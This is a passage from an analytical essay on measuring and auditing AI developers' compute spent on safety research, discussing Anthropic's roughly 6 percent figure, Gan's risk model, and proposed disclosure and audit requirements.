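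A minimum should exclude the run because counting it produces no new knowledge. In Gan's model, safety research starts with 5 percent of all compute. Half of the learning at that level needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising the share to 14.8 percent by diverting compute from customers therefore increases the rate of learning by about 36 percent. A company that reached the same share by relabelling part of a pretraining run would learn no faster than before. In the baseline scenario, diverting the compute at the best time cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, though these probabilities follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts.

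The proposal by Lifland and colleagues may offer some protection against this. Gan describes it as a minimum for "transparent" safety research. If "transparent" means that outsiders must be able to inspect the work, a developer could hardly count a pretraining run whose methods it keeps secret toward the minimum.

### The records that would narrow the range

For Anthropic, the figures above put the floor at about 6 percent of research and development compute and the ceiling anywhere from about 16 to 64 percent, depending on the size of the run and the treatment of experiments. A developer could reduce that uncertainty considerably by publishing the following:

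- The compute of each pretraining run, with its dates. This would replace the borrowed values of *p* and show whether a reported week included a run.
- A description of the total, including whether it covers pretraining, customer service, internal use and idle chips.
- The compute of mixed safety and capability work, on a separate line. The floor could then include the part that would stop without the safety programme.
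- The model that each safety experiment used. If most experiments used small or open-weight models, only the remainder could justify a high ceiling.
- The experiments that contributed to each released model, and those that served only a later one. This would limit how much exploration counts as shared.
- The compute for release tests, monitoring and classifiers, so that readers can include or exclude them according to their definition of the product.

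Most of this could come from the workload logs that auditors would need for a cap. Dean and Larsen would also have companies publish their conversion rates between types of chip, an estimate of the error in the disclosure, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen. Readers could use those descriptions to judge whether the work behind *s* was safety research.

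The error estimate matters especially for a small share. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditor. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the possible error is as large as Anthropic's whole safety share. That may be acceptable for enforcing a cap on capability work, which takes most of the compute in their example. Enforcing a minimum for safety work would require a more accurate count because the quantity is much smaller.

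An auditor must also check for compute missing from the records, which Lifland separates from checking that the visible compute follows the reported allocation. If a company reported 6 percent for safety but left out a fifth of its research and development compute, none of it used for safety research, the true share would be 4.8 percent. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations monitor its compute figures, and to give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Those evaluators could find out how Anthropic treated the pretraining run in its 6 percent figure without publishing the run's size.
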